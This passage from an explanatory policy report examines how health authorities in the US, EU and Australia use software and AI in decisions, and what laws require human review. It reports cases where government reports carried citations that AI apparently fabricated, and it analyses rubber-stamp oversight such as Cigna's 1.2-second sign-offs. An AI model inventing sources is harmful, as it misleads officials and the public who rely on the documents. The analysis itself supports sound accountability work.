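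By contrast, only 47% of decisions by Washington's contractor, Virtix Health, were approvals up to 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. CMS wrote to the company about "denial patterns that raise questions". The difference from Texas might reflect different requests, local coverage rules or dates, so it doesn't prove that Virtix wrongly refused requests. But because each state has a separate algorithm, patients can't rule out that the decision depends on where they live. In June, a group of House members complained in a letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) that CMS had released no comprehensive data.

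Politicians are still arguing over whether to keep the programme. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal. A month earlier, a House committee had approved a bill to bar any spending on WISeR, but it stalled. The temporary law that funds the government, including WISeR, runs out on 11 December 2026. CMS has considered extending the model to more urgent services. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF mentions cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. The original rules left out care where a delay could endanger the patient.

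### Which decisions go to software first

| Programme | Type of software | What it settles without a person | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian listings | Fixed rules | Listing low-risk medicines; cancelling an entry at the owner's request | Evaluating new prescription drugs |
| FDA imports (PREDICT) | Fixed rules | Releasing shipments | Holding or refusing them |
| Medicare (WISeR) | Varies by company; can include learned models | Approving treatments | Refusing them |
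| Arkansas home care | Fixed rules | Hours of care, up or down | Answers on the assessment form |

In three of these programmes, authorities automate decisions that are numerous, grant what applicants asked for, and can be reversed later. The TGA can cancel a listing, the FDA can recall a product, and a WISeR approval is provisional until Medicare pays the claim.

This is probably because refusals cause trouble for the authority. A company whose shipment is stuck at a port will hire a lawyer and demand an explanation, so an official needs to have one. Approvals draw no appeals, so automating them causes less trouble. But a wrong approval can still put a useless supplement on sale, let in contaminated seafood or cost taxpayers $21,200 for a skin substitute.

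Arkansas breaks the pattern because its software made thousands of unfavourable decisions about people who needed help to get dressed. These decisions were formally reversible too, since the state could restore someone's hours, but it could not undo the weeks they had spent without enough care. The recipients were poor and disabled, and a free legal service had to bring their cases. Officials may have expected less resistance from them than from importers, but this is speculation, and CMS's stated wish for consistency is a sufficient explanation. Either way, no general principle stopped the state from automating refusals, though a rule about public notice slowed it down.

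The harshest use of software among these programmes ran on fixed rules, and the one programme that allows learned models has the clearest requirement that a human make any refusal. The distinction between fixed rules and learned models therefore doesn't explain the pattern. CMS may have added the requirement because the companies use AI, which frightens people more than a formula does, but it would be worth having for formulas too.

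An agency can also get round a requirement that people make the refusals by moving a threshold, letting a queue grow or making the application so tiresome that people give up. To find out how much software decides in such a programme, an auditor would have to count the applicants who waited and those who gave up, as well as those who were refused.

European and international bodies have mostly described AI in supporting roles. The UK's medicines regulator bought an AI tool in 2020 to process the many side-effect reports it expected from COVID-19 vaccines. The World Health Organization's system for spotting outbreaks scans news and other public sources, and analysts judge which signals to follow up. Under guidance that the European Medicines Agency helped to publish in 2024, staff of European medicines agencies are expected to check what an LLM produces and be careful about what they type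 into it. All these uses are in the early steps of a decision.

### Reports with invented references

When a policy document is checked only by the people named as its authors, false references can get through. In May 2025 a US commission led by Kennedy, the health secretary, published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The news outlet NOTUS checked the references and found seven studies that didn't appear to exist. The report credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a paper she hadn't written. Some of the web links contained text that ChatGPT adds to its citations, a strong sign that someone had used it for at least part of the work. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government posted a corrected version, insisting that the substance hadn't changed.

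The same month, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a long-term plan for its health workforce, which the consulting firm Deloitte had written for nearly C$1.6 million. In November a local news outlet, The Independent, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of references, and that it stood by its recommendations.

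Both documents had gone through people who were accountable for them. The US commission had a 100-day deadline. In Canada, the province may have assumed that its expensive consultant had checked the sources, and each of the consultant's staff may have assumed that a colleague had. No one outside government was waiting for a decision that the invented studies could turn against them, as an importer or a Medicare patient might be, so no one there had a direct reason to check the sources. Journalists found the errors, in the Canadian case six months after publication.

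An invented study is one of the easiest AI errors to catch. The American report had more than 500 references, and at two minutes each, one person could have confirmed that they all existed in about 17 hours. Checking whether a real study supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer, so a government that skipped the first check is unlikely to have done this one. NOTUS also found that the report cited real studies for claims they didn't support.

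## Where the law requires a human decision

A court could throw out a drug approval that cited an invented study, whereas an invented study in a policy report rarely has legal consequences. The law may therefore do more than official promises to keep people involved in decisions such as drug approvals. Some laws assign a decision to a particular official, such as a minister or the head of an agency. Others require a person to review a machine's output, or require the authority to give reasons, whether a person or a machine worked them out. An agency can often follow all of these rules even if its officials do very little.

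### An approval that AI wrote and an official signed

Suppose an LLM writes the FDA's assessment of a new arthritis drug and recommends approval. The responsible official signs it after ten minutes, and somebody challenges the approval in court.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets a US court set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court spelled out the test in a 1983 case about airbags and seat belts. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational link between the facts and its choice. It fails if it ignored an important part of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence. The agency's lawyers can't substitute a better explanation in court, because judges consider only the reasons the agency gave when it decided.

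If the draft relied on a fabricated study or overlooked signs of heart damage, a court may well overturn the approval. If its reasons are sound, a court will probably uphold the approval, even if the official couldn't have explained them. Courts apply this test to the written explanation, which LLMs are good at producing. An agency that makes a general rule must also answer significant public comments, and a model could draft replies to 8,000 comments overnight. An agency worried about lawsuits may come to see AI drafts as legally safer than those written by its staff.

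The duty to give reasons does cover general policy, such as a Medicare coverage rule. But a court can enforce it only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's decisions on the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors who sued couldn't show that those decisions had harmed them. A judge may therefore never consider whether an approval was too lenient.

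A challenger could also argue that the wrong party made the decision. Drug law gives the power of approval to the health secretary, who has delegated it to FDA officials. In a 2004 case about telephone regulation, a federal appeals court held that an agency may delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress allows it. The agency may take outsiders' advice, but it may not rubber-stamp their decisions and call them advice. It is unclear whether an LLM from an outside supplier counts as staff, an adviser or a tool like a calculator. The rubber-stamp argument looks strong if the official signs whatever the model recommends, but weak if she studied the trial data herself.

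The Constitution also reserves significant federal powers for properly appointed officers. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the system in which an expert panel decides which preventive services insurers must cover without charge, because the health secretary can dismiss the panel's members and overrule their recommendations. An LLM can't hold federal office, so some officer has to answer for its decisions. That officer might be a secretary who has authority over the LLM but never reviews an individual file.

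Due process is the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. To decide how much procedure is fair, courts weigh what the person could lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government. Due process gives much more protection to a woman whose home care the state is cutting than to anyone affected by the arthritis drug, because the company got what it wanted and a patient whom the drug will harm next year hasn't lost anything yet. It also doesn't normally give people individual hearings on general rules, as the Supreme Court held in 1915 after Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver at once.

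Weighing mistakes could even count against a human check. If an AI makes so few errors that human reviewers introduce more than they correct, a court that cares about accuracy has little reason to require their review.

### How much the official read

In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, though subordinates may sift and analyse it first. The case concerned prices the Secretary of Agriculture had set at the Kansas City stockyards. When it returned to the court in 1941, the justices ruled that lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied. Judges now presume that officials did their work properly unless there is strong evidence of bad faith.

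The FDA has benefited from this presumption. In the 1970s a new commissioner signed rules on vitamins about two weeks after taking office. Opponents doubted that he could have considered their objections in that time and asked to question him, but a federal appeals court refused to allow it.

There are good reasons for the presumption. The head of an agency can't read everything, and without the presumption would spend much of the year in court. But the judges who developed it could assume that human subordinates had read the evidence. If AI does the sifting and analysis, the only human contribution may be ten minutes of an official's time and a signature, and the presumption makes it hard for anyone to see how little that was.

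Software could make it easier to prove that an official signed a decision without properly considering it. A computer log might show that the official had a 900-page drug assessment open for six minutes. Courts do examine how an official reached a decision when they have evidence of this kind. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that the reason he gave was a pretext. A log of reading times is weaker evidence, since the official may have discussed the drug with colleagues for weeks.

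### Five questions to answer first

In August 2026 Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, proposed that agencies settle such matters before they adopt an AI system. She sets out a five-part framework in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, published by a health law centre at Harvard. For the arthritis drug, the FDA would have to work through these points:

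1. Whose interests are at stake, including those of patients, the company and its rivals.
2. What kind of decision this is, how far it depends on values, and what reasons and procedures the law requires.
3. What the technology can do and how it fails, for example by missing a study or inventing one.
4. What human judgement it would replace, and whether that division of authority respects due process and the limits on delegation.
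5. Which other laws apply, such as civil rights law and the drug statutes.

Hoffmann criticizes existing federal assessments because they take the agency's use of AI as given and cover only how to reduce the risks. She wants the agency to decide first whether to use AI in the decision at all, and to seek public comment if it concludes that the benefits of a high-impact use outweigh the risks.

Her framework has no cut-off, so an agency determined to use AI could answer all five points and go ahead. It would still leave written answers, which a court could test against the evidence.

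### The White House memorandum

The main federal rules on agencies' own use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's health and safety, their rights or their access to government services.

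The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to meet this definition. One is the allocation of care under public insurance, a category that should cover WISeR. The list doesn't mention drug approvals, but the general definition would cover an approval if the official relied mainly on the AI.

For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. People affected must be able to get a timely human review and appeal "when appropriate". The agency must also provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", but this doesn't require a person to approve each decision.

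These terms have several limits. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI, so the memorandum wouldn't cover PREDICT as the health department describes it, or a federal version of the Arkansas formula. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks or seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a patient can't go to court to enforce it.

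M-25-21 still appears to be in force. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that the federal personnel office applied it to hiring in guidance dated 27 August 2026. That guidance gives an unusually clear test for whether human review is a rubber stamp. The AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently examines the underlying record and the decision's logic, but it is if she approves the output without examining the record, and the safeguards then apply.

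By that test, the ten-minute signature on the arthritis drug would make the FDA's use of AI high-impact. But agencies classify their own uses, and an agency that claims its officials review everything independently doesn't have to test the system. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact because it doesn't make the decision directly, even though it can strongly influence the outcome.

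Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some had met the deadline, while others had moved uses out of the high-impact category. The health department, which includes the FDA and CMS, had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop's questions. Hardly any agency had used a waiver, but that could change. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, including its bans on particular uses. Agencies mostly report on themselves under M-25-21, whereas drug makers are inspected by the FDA.

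### Europe's two articles

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. These exceptions are narrower when the decision uses health data.

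In 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling made it harder to get round the word "solely" by adding a token human approval. By the same reasoning, an AI's recommendation to refuse someone home care could count as an automated decision if staff nearly always follow it.

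Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals. A patient can invoke it if software refuses her a drug that the health service covers for others, but not if a national agency has decided not to cover the drug for anyone, because that decision is about the drug, not about her. It doesn't cover drug approvals or school closures either, so the decisions that affect the most people are outside its scope.

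Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires an authority that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these articles come close to three of the tests of a meaningful role: understanding, freedom to disagree and power over the outcome. But they set no minimum time for a review and don't generally require a person to approve each decision.

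They also apply to only some of the work of health authorities:

| Use of AI | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether someone qualifies for public healthcare or benefits | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for people's health insurance | Yes |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes |
| Safety functions in many medical devices | Yes, as part of a regulated product |
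| Assessing a drug application | Not listed |
| Choosing which factories to inspect | Not listed |
| Drafting a coverage rule or a public health measure | Not listed |

Even a listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. That exception could matter a lot, because much of AI's influence comes at the preparatory stage.

Article 14 doesn't apply to the listed uses yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review explains. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. AI inside medical devices and other regulated products has its own timetable.

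### Refusals that only a clinician may make

Some US states have much blunter rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Texas law forbids the firms that review such cases from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, using independent judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

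Arizona's wording addresses a problem that has already occurred. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals in two months, after software flagged the claims. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process applied only to care that patients had already received. But on paper, all of those signatures would have satisfied a law that required only a doctor's decision.

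Independent judgement is hard to verify, though. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that a requirement nobody can check gives little protection. A state could check for independent judgement by requiring insurers to report how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they reject the software's proposal.

These laws don't govern traditional Medicare, and they allow software to approve care. They protect patients from automated refusals, which is a narrower aim than keeping people in charge of health policy.

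### Australia after Robodebt

Australia has not written human decisions into law, despite the scandal over Robodebt, an automated scheme that its welfare agency ran from the mid-2010s. The scheme spread people's yearly income evenly across the year and compared the result with what they had reported every two weeks. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The scheme would have assumed she earned A$500 a fortnight all year and treated her truthful reports of no income as false.

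Robodebt wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Santow and Sacher (2026) put the eventual cost to taxpayers at about A$2 billion. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, found the scheme unlawful and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted every recommendation, at least in principle.

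Three years later neither the framework nor the body existed, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, but the health department had introduced a new algorithm for aged care. Since November 2025 a human assessor has interviewed each older person who needs help at home, and fixed rules have turned the answers into one of eight funding levels, from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* explains that the government removed assessors' power to override the result, against expert advice, because it wanted consistency. An error of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

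People could ask for an internal review. Aged Care Guide reports that 132 reviews changed the original result or set it aside, 92 upheld it, and another 215 people withdrew. Of the decided reviews, 59% favoured the person, though people with strong cases were probably more likely to ask.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said the way the department had introduced the system was "unreasonable". He found that the department hadn't understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, and he wanted the law to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Since July assessors have been able to refer a wrong result to the department, but UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that he doubts this is enough. The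 Senate has passed a bill to restore the override, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews published *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A Senate committee was still calling for a change in the law in late November, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

Parliament moved faster to permit automation. In August it passed a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*). The bill's explanatory memorandum described computers making "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. That goes well beyond the yes-or-no checks that Australia's medicines regulator has long left to software under section 7C. A late amendment requires the scheme's chief executive to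 publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). Seven days leaves little time to change a system before it starts.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September to set one standard for the whole government. It would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions and a power to override them, and it would give everyone affected a right to a fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because the Attorney-General's department is working on its own framework, on which it finished a public consultation in January 2025.

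### Lawsuits and disclosure

Even where no law requires a human decision, the prospect of a lawsuit can make an authority more careful. Hoffmann describes a successful class action against TennCare, Tennessee's programme for people on low incomes, for wrongly ending people's coverage, partly because of its computerised eligibility system. She also describes a suit accusing the insurer UnitedHealth of using AI to deny people in the private version of Medicare care after hospital stays. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the defendants to disclose the AI's error rates.

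The plaintiffs allege an error rate of 90%, meaning that nine out of ten appealed refusals were reversed. This doesn't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong. If 1,000 people were refused and ten appealed, nine reversals wouldn't establish how many of the other 990 refusals were wrong. The company's own figures could provide that information, but outsiders may only be able to get them through a court order.

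An executive who expects to explain an error rate in court has a reason to lower it, and perhaps to pay for reviewers who have time to read what they review. But she could also decide not to measure it, so that the company has no figure to disclose. The threat of having to explain the rate in court therefore works best alongside a duty to test, such as the one in M-25-21.

Agencies can only disclose what they keep. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US National Archives (NARA) told agencies that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create federal records, and that using AI for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. Whether a prompt or an AI draft counts as a record depends partly on whether the agency relied on it to make a decision. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial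 Intelligence Materials* lets agencies destroy some records once they no longer need them or have produced the next version.

For the arthritis drug, the final assessment would be kept, but the model's first draft might not be. Without that draft, nobody could check whether the official had changed anything.
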